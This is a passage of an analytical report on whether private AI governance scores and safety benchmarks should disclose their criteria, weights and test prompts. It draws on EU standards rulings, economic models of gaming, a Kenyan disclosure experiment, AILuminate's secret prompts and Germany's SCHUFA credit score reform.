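| Future of Life Institute's index | All 37 indicators | Equal for domains, none fixed within them | Grading sheets and survey replies | Roughly, from rounded grades |
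| Global Index on Responsible AI | All 38 indicators | All | Survey data and processing scripts | Yes |

The comparison is a little unfair when it comes to publishing evidence, because non-profits mostly score public documents, while AIQA and CoverVector examine clients' internal records, which they cannot simply post online. This difference does not justify withholding criteria and weights.

### Who pays for the method

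Owners need to recover the cost of developing their schemes. Suppose a scheme costs $1 million to develop and $15,000 to apply to each client. At $25,000 per assessment, the owner needs 100 clients to break even. A rival that copies the method could charge $16,000 and make a profit on its first client.

The need to recover costs supports some kind of ownership, but not necessarily secrecy. In the example, copying saves the rival $1 million but does not give it the original's reputation. An insurer that asks for a HITRUST certificate will not accept a cheaper one under another name, even if the criteria are identical. The trademark therefore protects much of the owner's income without preventing anyone from reading or criticising the method. It protects less when a scheme is new and few buyers know its name, as with both AIQA and CoverVector.

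Owners also worry about weaker versions of their schemes. A copy of Northgate's scheme could give full marks for an audit that is only planned and still look like the original to a hurried buyer. A trademark again solves most of the problem, because the copy would need a different name. A no-derivatives licence goes further and bars people from publishing any altered version, including a stricter one.

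Free riding can also change who pays. Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds. Between those years, Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average than Moody's, but the gap closed after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers.

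AI scores may face the same pressure. AIQA treats the organisations it rates as clients, and it has an agreement with SecureSky, a security firm to which it can refer them when an assessment reveals weaknesses. CoverVector sometimes works directly with the companies whose risks it scores, and also helps brokers present those risks to insurers. An insurer should want to know whether such a firm has ever told a client that its risk was too high to insure. Published criteria would make a lenient score easier to recognise, though they would not remove the conflict of interest.

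Ownership can also make a scheme hard to leave. A company that has organised its records around 250 private data points, or an insurer that bases its prices on one score, will accept some increase in fees before it switches. If the criteria were public, a competitor could offer to score the same records, and the owner would have more reason to keep its fees down.

Contracts can restrict criticism more than intellectual property law does. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. A scheme owner could put a similar clause in its client agreement, which would stop the organisations best placed to see its mistakes from describing them publicly.

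### When the law relies on a paid standard

The case for charging readers is weakest when a text has legal effect. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission judges that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains, this gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its approach is sufficient.

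Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four such standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, the body that had adopted them. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in disclosing them overrides those commercial interests. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark.

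The two sides disagreed about what the ruling meant. In a press release quoted by Euronews (2024), the applicants' lawyers claimed that it would require "a full reset" of the European system and argued that national standards bodies could no longer sell documents that the Commission had to give away. CEN-CENELEC (2024), speaking for CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, pointed out that the Court had not adopted the applicants' main argument, that harmonised standards should have no copyright at all. So far, events have been closer to CEN-CENELEC's reading. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* reports that national bodies set up platforms to provide access. Being able to read a standard does not in itself give a critic the right to republish it.

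The next dispute was over international standards. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission in December 2024 for granting access to their documents. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argued among other things that the Commission had not considered whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones.

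A case about cigarettes has since made that argument harder to sustain. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the methods ignore the way smokers partly block the filter. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people must have free access to ISO standards of this kind and that the EU must bear the cost (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But the foundation had been able to read the standards, so it could not insist on a different method.

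CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) stresses that the ruling leaves copyright untouched. That is correct, but the standards bodies now need the EU, rather than readers, to pay for access.

The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, arrived a few months later. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, should manage quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17 of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) offers the text as a paid download, but after the two rulings anyone has a strong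 claim to read it free of charge. Free access is less urgent because a July regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Free access to a finished standard does not show who shaped it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee that drafts the AI standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

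US law has moved in a similar direction on different grounds. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law because its non-commercial copying was fair use. Neither this reasoning nor the European rulings would apply to a purely private rating such as the AIQ Score or VectorIQ. But if a legislature reduced liability for companies that reached a certain score, the rating's owner would find it much harder to defend private criteria.

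## Whether secrecy prevents gaming

The best argument for hiding a scheme's weights is that an AI developer that could not tell which criteria counted most would work on all of them. Pupils will neglect geometry if they know that most of an exam's marks are for algebra, so hiding the weights makes them study both. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted candidates for the civil service to prepare the whole syllabus because they could not predict the questions. In 2004 the British academics Bevan and Hood made the same case for hospitals, which had learned to game the National Health Service's published performance indicators.

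Organisations do game published formulas. U.S. News has published the weights for its law school ranking, which in 2013 gave 20% to graduates' success in finding jobs and 25% to selectivity. Some schools created jobs for their own graduates, and some cut full-time places to raise the median test score of their students. Secret weights might not have stopped them. A school that hires its own graduates gains as long as employment has any weight, so U.S. News would have to change its definition of a job to end the practice.

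### A coin toss between two sets of weights

Ederer and colleagues worked out when uncertainty about weights leads to more balanced effort. In their model, a principal pays an agent for work on two tasks. Similarly, a scheme owner could award Northgate points for testing models and protecting whistleblowers. One task is 20% more expensive for Northgate than the other, but the owner doesn't know which.

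If the owner publishes equal weights, Northgate puts all its effort into the easier task, where each point takes less work. The owner could correct for this by giving more weight to the harder task, but it would have to know which task that is. Letting companies choose between two published formulas doesn't solve the problem either, because a company that finds testing easier can pick the formula that favours testing. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas can get both kinds of company to work on both tasks.

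The owner can instead announce two formulas and toss a coin to choose between them after the companies have done their work. One formula rewards testing at a rate β and whistleblowing at a lower rate kβ, and the other does the reverse. Concentrating on one task is now a gamble, so a company that dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. If λ is the cost of the harder task relative to the easier one, and r measures the company's dislike of risk, the gap between its efforts on the two tasks is

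ln[(λ − k) ÷ (1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)].

The gap shrinks if the company dislikes risk more, if the tasks are closer in cost, or if the two formulas differ more. In this example λ is 1.2 and k is 0, so only one of the tasks will count. The total cost of effort is the same in every row:

| Northgate's dislike of risk | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 42 |
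| One fifth as strong | 68 | 27 |
| None | 100 | 0 |

The owner gains from the coin toss only if it values balance enough. If it cares three times as much about the weaker area as about the stronger one, the first row is worth (3 × 42 + 50) / 4 = 44 to it and the last row only 25. If it cares about both equally, the first row is worth 46 and the last row 50, so the coin toss leaves the owner worse off.

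The coin toss also exposes the agent to extra risk, which the principal has to pay for. Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent doesn't mind risk much, or if the principal's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one task. The coin toss is better if the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if the agent strongly dislikes risk and the principal can measure performance precisely.

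A scheme with grade cut-offs may not meet the condition about risk. Suppose a company scores 50 in both areas, needs 65 for a B, and can add 20 points in total. A coin flip decides whether the formula weights the areas 80/20 or 20/80. If the company splits the points evenly, it scores 60 under either formula and misses the B. If it puts them all into one area, it has an even chance of scoring 66 or 54. A company that cares only about the B will therefore gamble on one area, although the owner wanted it to improve both.

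The coin toss in the model also differs from the secrecy that most scheme owners practise, because the agent knows both formulas and the odds, and only the result is uncertain. An owner could copy this by publishing two sets of weights in advance, drawing one at random after the deadline for evidence, and announcing the result so that anyone could recompute the totals. Fixed secret weights become less effective with each edition, because a company can estimate them from published scores. The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to the model, since its reviewers decide afterwards what to emphasise. Ederer and colleagues note that letting the principal choose the formula later balances the agent's effort in much the same way.

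But randomly drawn weights would be hard to defend to those who rely on the scores. If SaferAI drew the weight of governance at random, whether Anthropic or OpenAI came first could depend on the draw. The model omits buyers and insurers who need the score to mean the same thing each year.

### Too few checks to go round

A scheme owner may also be unable to check everything it cares about. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this with policing a road. Suppose drivers gain $20 from speeding along any one mile, the fine is $300 and the road is 100 miles long. With ten officers at secret locations, the expected fine is $30 a mile, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. With only five, the expected fine falls to $15, and drivers speed everywhere. The police would then do better to announce where the five officers are, since drivers would at least slow down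 on those five miles.

Lazear applies the same logic to exams. Pupils who find learning hard may give up if anything could be on the exam, and they learn more if the teacher tells them what to study. Pupils who learn easily will cover the whole subject if the exam is unpredictable.

AI developers differ in a similar way. A company with two people working on safety cannot prepare for dozens of possible questions, so a published list of ten essential measures would probably do more to improve its safety work. A large laboratory can prepare for all of the questions, and an unpredictable check gives it a reason to. A scheme owner that rates both could publish a minimum that every company must meet and add unannounced checks for the largest.

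Lazear's argument is stronger for test items than for weights. No tester can try every harmful request on a model, so it has to choose a sample and decide whether to reveal it. A governance scheme with 40 criteria can usually score all of them, so it doesn't need to choose a sample.

### When companies guess wrong

Even when a rater keeps its method secret, the organisations it rates usually have some idea of what it wants, because they compare notes and hire advisers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when that idea is slightly wrong.

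Suppose companies scoring 60 or more are safe enough to deserve a B, and any company can add up to 5 points through cosmetic changes. The scheme's owner expects this and sets the cut-off at 65. If the cut-off is public, every company that starts at 60 or above ends up with at least 65 and gets the B, while companies that start below 60 cannot reach 65. The owner grades every company correctly, even though many have gamed the score.

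Suppose the owner keeps the cut-off secret and companies believe it is 63. Those between 60 and 63 raise their scores to 63 and stop. Those between 63 and 65 think they have already passed and do nothing. All of them fail, although they deserve a B. The companies are wrong only about scores between 63 and 65, but the mistake affects every company from 60 to 65. If they believe the cut-off is 67 instead, those between 60 and 62 think it is out of reach and don't try.

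Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. This difference can be negative, because people's wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's mistakes. But it is always positive if the share of people whose result changes because of secrecy is more than twice the rule's error rate when people know it.

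The researchers also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Their simulated applicants could change six features, such as the number of credit inquiries, and had to infer the lender's rule from other people's results. When applicants saw only a few results, secrecy made the rule about 9 percentage points less accurate, and the lender turned down about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have got a loan under a public rule. When applicants saw 4,096 results, secrecy still made the rule about 4 points less accurate.

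These losses depend on the lender having raised its threshold, assuming applicants would know exactly how to meet it, and then kept the rule secret. A lender could allow for wrong guesses if it could predict them, but it would need to know what applicants believed. The simulation also used computer models of applicants, and real people may respond less neatly.

Still, the results are bad for small developers, which are less likely to know how a secret scheme graded others or to have an adviser who does. Organised outsiders can narrow this gap in knowledge. For example, a campaign collected people's data to reconstruct the formula of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which used to defend secrecy as a protection against manipulation.

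### An experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested disclosure on more than 1,500 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones. In the last part of the study, it offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if it guessed from their phone use that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The app guessed using a simple formula that added up a few behaviours, such as calls made and texts sent.

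The researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. One group learned only what kind of person the app was looking for, such as high earners. The other group also saw the formula and could use sliders to work out how much a change in behaviour would earn them. People in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app rounded its rates to amounts such as three shillings for every ten texts, according to Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix to the study.

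They also compared two kinds of formula. The ordinary one used whatever best predicted income or another characteristic when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. To build the other, "strategy-robust" formula, the team first paid participants to change single behaviours and measured how they responded. People found it much easier to send extra texts than to make extra calls, so when predicting income, this formula gave texts sent about a quarter of the weight they had in the ordinary one, while calls kept most of theirs.

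The researchers measured error as the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them:

| Formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. The robust formula, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary formula in secret, and about 11% higher than its own in secret. The better design therefore avoided more than half of the increase in error from disclosure, but not all of it. The estimates are fairly uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points for the 23% and 4.2 for the 9.3%. The same team's 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6% for these two increases.

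Secrecy did make gaming harder. Across all the formulas, participants who knew only the target changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. When they could see the formula, participants moved in the rewarded direction about three quarters of the time. But they had only a week for each challenge and at most $10 to gain, and the researchers never gave the secret version to anyone who had already seen a formula for the same characteristic. An AI developer can study the same index for years and pay consultants to help.

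Owners can respond to gaming by revising a secret formula, much as AIQA reviews its weights each year. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with their data, accuracy improved for about four rounds of revision and then began to fall. The formula for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than it was before the first revision. Each revision corrected for the last round of gaming but encouraged a different kind.

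The Kenyan results probably overstate the harm that disclosure would do to a governance scheme. Making more calls does not raise anybody's income, so every change that participants made to earn the reward was gaming. But a developer that commissions an outside audit to raise its score may also become safer.

### Credit models and crash tests

The credit ratings of structured debt before the 2008 financial crisis are often used as an argument against disclosure. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts, then divided the income from each pool into slices, with the safest slice paid first. Rating agencies gave banks access to their models, so bankers could test a planned deal, see how large a slice would earn the top AAA rating, and swap loans in and out to make that slice larger.

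One weakness was that the agencies looked at the average credit score of the borrowers in a pool, as Michael Lewis describes in *The Big Short* (2010). A pool in which everyone scores 615 has the same average as one in which half score 550 and half score 680, but the second contains many more people who are likely to default. Averaging also lets Eastmoor's excellent testing make up for its poor governance. Secrecy might have delayed the bankers, but a limit on the share of borrowers with low scores would have removed the advantage.

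The rating agencies' unpublished judgements were no safer than their published models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs. A leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model supported, and the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The banks that wanted the ratings also paid for them, and an agency can please its clients with either a public or a secret model, so the crisis does not show how much of the damage came from disclosure.

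Carmakers are a cleaner example, because the tester had no reason to flatter them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier at 40 miles an hour, hitting only the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, "good", for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned the same rating for protecting the passenger. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side the institute tested and left the other side weaker.

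The test made drivers safer even though carmakers knew which side would be tested. The institute could have chosen the side by coin toss and kept it secret, which would have given carmakers a reason to strengthen both, much as in Ederer and colleagues' model. Instead, it began rating passenger-side protection as well in 2017. This requires crashing more cars, but buyers can see how each side performed and carmakers know what they have to do. Hiding the crash test's weight in the overall rating would not have made passengers safer.

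### Public hazards and secret prompts

If a model refuses 99% of 1,000 harmful test requests that its developer has never seen, it will probably refuse most similar requests too. That inference fails once the developer has trained the model on those requests. Publishing a weight changes what companies have reason to work on, but the underlying measurements can stay as good as before.

MLCommons, an industry association, publishes the hazard categories for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, but keeps the official test prompts secret. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Half of its 24,000 prompts are for practice and half are for the official test. MLCommons has released 1,200 of the practice prompts under an open licence, so outsiders can judge what kind of prompts the benchmark uses.

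Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the published rules for its category. MLCommons then compares the number of violations with that of a reference system made up of openly available models:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
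| Fair | Up to three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

A model tested on 12,000 prompts can give at most 12 violating responses and still be rated "excellent". Knowing the cut-offs doesn't help a developer cheat the way knowing the official prompts would, because the obvious way to move from "good" to "very good" is to make the model give fewer violating responses.

In 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer developers private benchmarks as a service, with practice tests to help them adjust a model and official tests to produce verified results. A risk label will summarise the results for buyers and other non-specialists. Google and Microsoft develop models that these benchmarks can test, so buyers will want to know who inside the programme can see the official prompts.

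Practice tests make a secret benchmark more useful because developers can use them to find and fix weaknesses. They can also reveal memorisation. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice set. A buyer could make this comparison only if MLCommons published both results. Repeating the official test is a separate risk, because a developer that takes it ten times and publishes only the best result may owe part of its grade to luck, even if it never sees a prompt.

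Secret prompts can leak during testing. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt and could store it. A promise not to retain data, such as the one Anthropic describes for its outside evaluators, therefore protects the benchmark as well as the tester's privacy. Without such a promise, the benchmark's owner has to keep replacing the prompts.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding flawed prompts. A prompt in the "privacy" category might be harmless, or so badly worded that refusing it proves nothing. The open sample gives some idea of how common such mistakes are, if MLCommons wrote the official prompts the same way. MLCommons can also publish old prompts once it has replaced them.

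### Audits and documents

Governance criteria seldom include anything like a secret test prompt. Northgate knows, or can easily guess, that a safety scheme will cover outside audits and whistleblowing. It may not know how much each one counts, but hiding the weights can discourage things it shouldn't.

Suppose a company has neither an outside audit nor a whistleblowing policy. A thorough audit would cost $200,000, while a lawyer could draft a policy for $2,000. Either would raise its criterion from zero to full marks. The company is willing to pay up to $20,000 for each point on its total score, and knows only that each criterion's weight is between 1% and 12%.

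The policy is worth writing whatever its weight, since even at 1% it earns a point for $2,000. The audit is worth buying only if its weight is at least 10%. If the owner publishes the true weight of 12%, the company commissions the audit, which earns 12 points at about $17,000 each. If the weight is secret and the company assumes a middle value such as 6.5%, it expects to pay about $31,000 a point and decides against the audit. Secrecy has then discouraged the expensive improvement without discouraging the cheap paperwork.

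If the true weight were 3% and the company overestimated it, secrecy would also lead the company to commission an audit that it would otherwise have skipped. But an owner that wants companies to have audits can raise the weight and publish it.

Disclosing the weights helps most when meeting a criterion is itself an improvement, for example when an outside auditor has examined the safety framework, or a board committee has the power to stop a release and has used it. A company that does these things only for the points has still done them. But the criterion must be specific enough. If "an outside audit" includes a two-day review by a friendly consultant, companies will buy that instead, whether or not they know the weight. Northgate's scheme reduces this problem by reserving its top mark for independent, published audits.

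A company can meet some criteria with a document that changes nothing in practice. A whistleblowing policy may sit unread on the company's intranet, and a plan for dangerous capabilities may not affect any release. If a scheme gives such documents a lot of weight and publishes the weight, companies will write longer ones. Hiding the weight might reduce the length a little, but it would be better to award most of the marks for evidence that staff use the policy, such as the number of reports they made and what happened afterwards. Similarly, the better formula in Kenya relied less on behaviour that people could change easily.

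Secrecy helps when assessors choose what to inspect. A scheme's owner can announce that assessors will read ten of a company's incident reports without saying which ten. Suppose 20 of the company's 200 reports are incomplete. If the assessors choose ten at random, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one incomplete report. If they name the ten in advance, the company can fix those and leave the rest. The same applies to choosing which employees to interview about whistleblowing. The criterion, its weight and the number of checks can all be public, as long as the company doesn't know which files the assessors will open.

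## How disclosure affects trust in a score

A buyer trusts Northgate's B if they accept it without asking how the assessors arrived at it. The score is trustworthy only if the assessors got their facts right, followed their own rules and measured something that matters. People can trust a score that isn't trustworthy, as investors did with the AAA ratings on structured debt before the 2008 crisis. A careful new scheme may produce trustworthy scores that no insurer trusts because none has heard of it.

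The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has long argued that it is a mistake to aim for more trust. People should trust only those who deserve it, so they need evidence they can judge. By this standard, publishing a scheme's weights is worthwhile if it helps readers tell good scores from bad ones, even if they trust some scores less as a result. Thaddeus, for example, rightly lowered trust in Columbia's ranking.

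The evidence people need depends on how they use the score. A rated organisation wants to predict its score and contest it afterwards. Northgate can predict its score from the weights and the five rungs of the audit scale, but to contest its 2 it also needs the assessor's reasons and someone obliged to answer its objection. A relying party mainly wants to compare companies, so it needs to know that Northgate and Eastmoor faced the same criteria and that a B means the same this year as last year. Most members of the public will never check a score, so they look for evidence of independence, such as who paid for the assessment and who chose the assessors. Publishing the weights helps Northgate a great deal but gives the public almost no evidence of independence.

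### SCHUFA's secret formula

Germany's largest credit bureau, the private company SCHUFA, recently moved from a secret scoring method to a published one. It holds data on about 68 million people, which around 11,000 businesses, including banks, phone companies and online shops, can look up (Jäger 2026, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*). A poor score can cost someone a loan, a phone contract or a flat.

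For years SCHUFA explained which factors went into its scores but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). Under the old method, SCHUFA summarised people's records under headings such as previous payment defaults and use of credit, then assigned each person to a statistical group of people with similar past records. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind six scores for different industries, and quotes a description of over 100 of these criteria as partly hard to explain.

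The campaign to reconstruct the formula began in 2018, when two non-profits asked people to donate their SCHUFA reports. More than 3,000 did. Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. They found that SCHUFA rated some people as an increased risk even though it held no negative information about them. Because the donors were volunteers, the journalists could not tell how common this was. The formula stayed secret, but in 2022 SCHUFA released an online simulator that showed in seven steps how the most important factors affect a score.

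### Twelve criteria that people can add up

*The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026) reports that SCHUFA introduced its new method on 17 March 2026. The score is now the sum of the points for 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. It says it made the change mainly because people's buying habits had changed since the previous scores were developed in 2016 and because people wanted more control over their data.

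Jäger lists the points for each criterion. The last column of the table gives the score of an invented customer who has always paid on time, has no loans, and has had the same bank, credit card and address for decades:

| Criterion | Possible points | Customer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 81 |
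| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 94 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0 to 117 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0 to 99 | 99 |
| New instalment loans in the past year | 0 to 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0 to 19 | 9 |
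| Mortgage | 0 to 55 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100 to 999 | 934 |

If this customer moves house, the points for the address drop to zero and the total falls to 840. Before March 2026 nobody outside SCHUFA could have made that calculation. SCHUFA gives no score to minors, people it knows too little about, or people who have not settled a default.

The points also let readers compare the criteria. A person loses 164 points for a default they have just settled and 112 points for one they settled two years ago. Under SCHUFA's published rule, someone who opens three bank accounts or credit cards within a year, more than 28 days apart, gets zero points instead of 117. A person who keeps switching banks to get better terms can therefore lose slightly more than someone who settled an unpaid bill two years ago. SCHUFA defends counting inquiries by saying that people with several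 of them default more often. That may be true, but a critic would need the default rates to check whether 117 points is the right penalty.

Some of SCHUFA's claims about the new score are easier to check than its claims about the old one. SCHUFA says it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in the old score for banks to around 20%. The two criteria that count inquiries are worth at most 216 of the new score's 999 points, or 22%, which is consistent with the 20% figure. Outsiders can't check the 40% figure because the old formula is still secret.

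### Complaints after the change

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose ratings fell sharply although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One had more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts, but scored 695. Another person's rating had just risen under the old method, then fell steeply under the new one a day later.

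People who asked SCHUFA for an explanation sometimes received only a general description of the method, or no reply. One person who wanted to correct the date recorded for an address learned that they would need an official certificate, which the authorities charge a fee to issue. Others understood their score but thought the criteria were unfair. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for a short history of contracts and addresses, which is normal at that age.

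These cases are complaints, so they are not a representative sample. The advice centres record unusually striking cases in detail, and vzbv warns against inferring from them how often such problems occur. People whose scores went up also had little reason to seek advice.

vzbv acknowledges that SCHUFA had told consumers the old and new scores are not directly comparable, and that SCHUFA says it is working on how it treats people who change providers. Jäger reports that SCHUFA responded to the complaint about age by saying that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the "good" or "excellent" classes, and that a score can improve quickly. A consumer advice centre also considers this complaint only partly justified, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge*.

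SCHUFA's point about comparability is fair, but it doesn't explain the drop. Full disclosure of a new method can't explain why someone's rating changed if the old method is still secret. People can use the table to work out why their new score is 695, but to find out why they went from "excellent" to "acceptable", they would also need the old formula, which SCHUFA has never published.

Many of the other complaints are about whether the score is valid. The person with €300,000 can see from the table that savings earn no points. Another person asked what their home had to do with their finances, a reasonable question about a criterion worth up to 94 points. People can make such objections more precisely now that they know the points. A rise in complaints after disclosure could therefore mean the score got worse, or only that people can see what is wrong with it.

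A points table is also of limited use to people who never look at it. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey by the price comparison site Verivox in which most respondents had never looked up their score. Only about one in ten had a largely accurate idea of how SCHUFA calculates it, and many wrongly believed that a high income or savings would help. The survey appeared a day after the reform, so it describes what people knew under the old method and would be worth repeating in a year or two.

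vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* asks for more than a published formula. It wants a rule that credit bureaus must inform people when a company reports a default against them, and must employ enough staff to answer queries quickly. Both demands are meant to help people contest a score. Someone whose bank has confused them with another customer gains little from knowing that a default lowers a score by 164 points unless SCHUFA also corrects the record.

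### Scores outside the table

In September 2026, NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had been offering banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Banks requested it about 300 times a week, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). The score uses different criteria and weights, and some large customers can buy extra data from a pool of up to 40 items, such as how many loans a person has.

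SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new score would replace the six industry scores by the end of 2028. That is consistent with its public statements, but SCHUFA has also advertised that people and companies now see the same score and can talk on an equal footing. Someone who sees a score of 934 before applying for a mortgage may find that the bank has used a different one.

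SCHUFA seems to have lost some goodwill over the news. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in a trade publication that had welcomed the reform, accused the company of trampling the trust that had just begun to grow. The commentary accepted that a bank needs a different model for a €500,000 mortgage than for a €5,000 consumer loan. It objected to the gap between the openness SCHUFA advertised and the tools it offered business customers. This is one commentator's reaction, and nobody seems to have measured whether public trust in SCHUFA fell afterwards.

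The new score also spread slowly. Jäger reported in April that about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners would use it at first, and that the company expected half to do so by the end of the year. Banks would not switch until 2028. So during 2026 the score people could recompute was often not the one used to decide their application. The law has since begun to close this gap. *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (taz, 2026) reports a federal court ruling on the old score, and *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) describes a duty, in force since 20 November, to disclose what influences a score most.

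Widespread use of a score is evidence that people trust it, but is easily mistaken for evidence that it is trustworthy. Members of the German parliament asked the government whether it considered private credit bureaus suitable for judging people's ability to pay. In its reply, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government said that demand for scores showed that companies considered them suitable. Asked how many of the bureaus' entries were wrong, it said that it had no information, though the error rate would have been better evidence of suitability than demand. The government is funding a study, due to run until the end of 2026, of what a fair and open credit score would require.

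### Experiments on explaining a score

SCHUFA changed its criteria, weights and presentation at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the public's reaction was due to disclosure. Experiments can separate these effects.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested three levels of disclosure on 103 students in an online course. The students marked each other's work, and software adjusted the marks to allow for lenient or careless markers. Some students saw only their final grade. Others also read a short explanation of the adjustment. A third group saw the explanation, the original marks and how the software had changed them.

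In Kizilcec's study of 103 students, disclosure made no difference to those who got the grade they had expected. Among students who got a lower grade than expected, those who saw only the grade trusted the system less. The short explanation prevented this loss of trust, but adding the original marks brought back the loss. One possible reason is that the marks revealed how much the markers disagreed. If so, the students who lost trust after seeing them may have judged the grades more accurately than those who read only the explanation. The sample was small, since only some of the students were disappointed and Kizilcec had divided them among three groups.

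The Future of Life Institute must similarly choose whether to publish its reviewers' individual grades. If it did, a company with a C+ might find that one reviewer had given it a B and demand to know why the others hadn't. Keeping the grades confidential may therefore preserve trust in the index, though it also hides disagreement among reviewers.

For *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen had participants read about a public authority that used an algorithm in refusing a visa application or suspecting welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the authority explained its result. Explanations increased trust more than access did, though the effects differed between the two cases. An owner that wants Northgate to trust its score of 2 might therefore do better to explain it than to publish all its scoring scripts. But explanations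 come from the owner, while access lets independent experts look for mistakes that the owner has missed or would prefer not to disclose.

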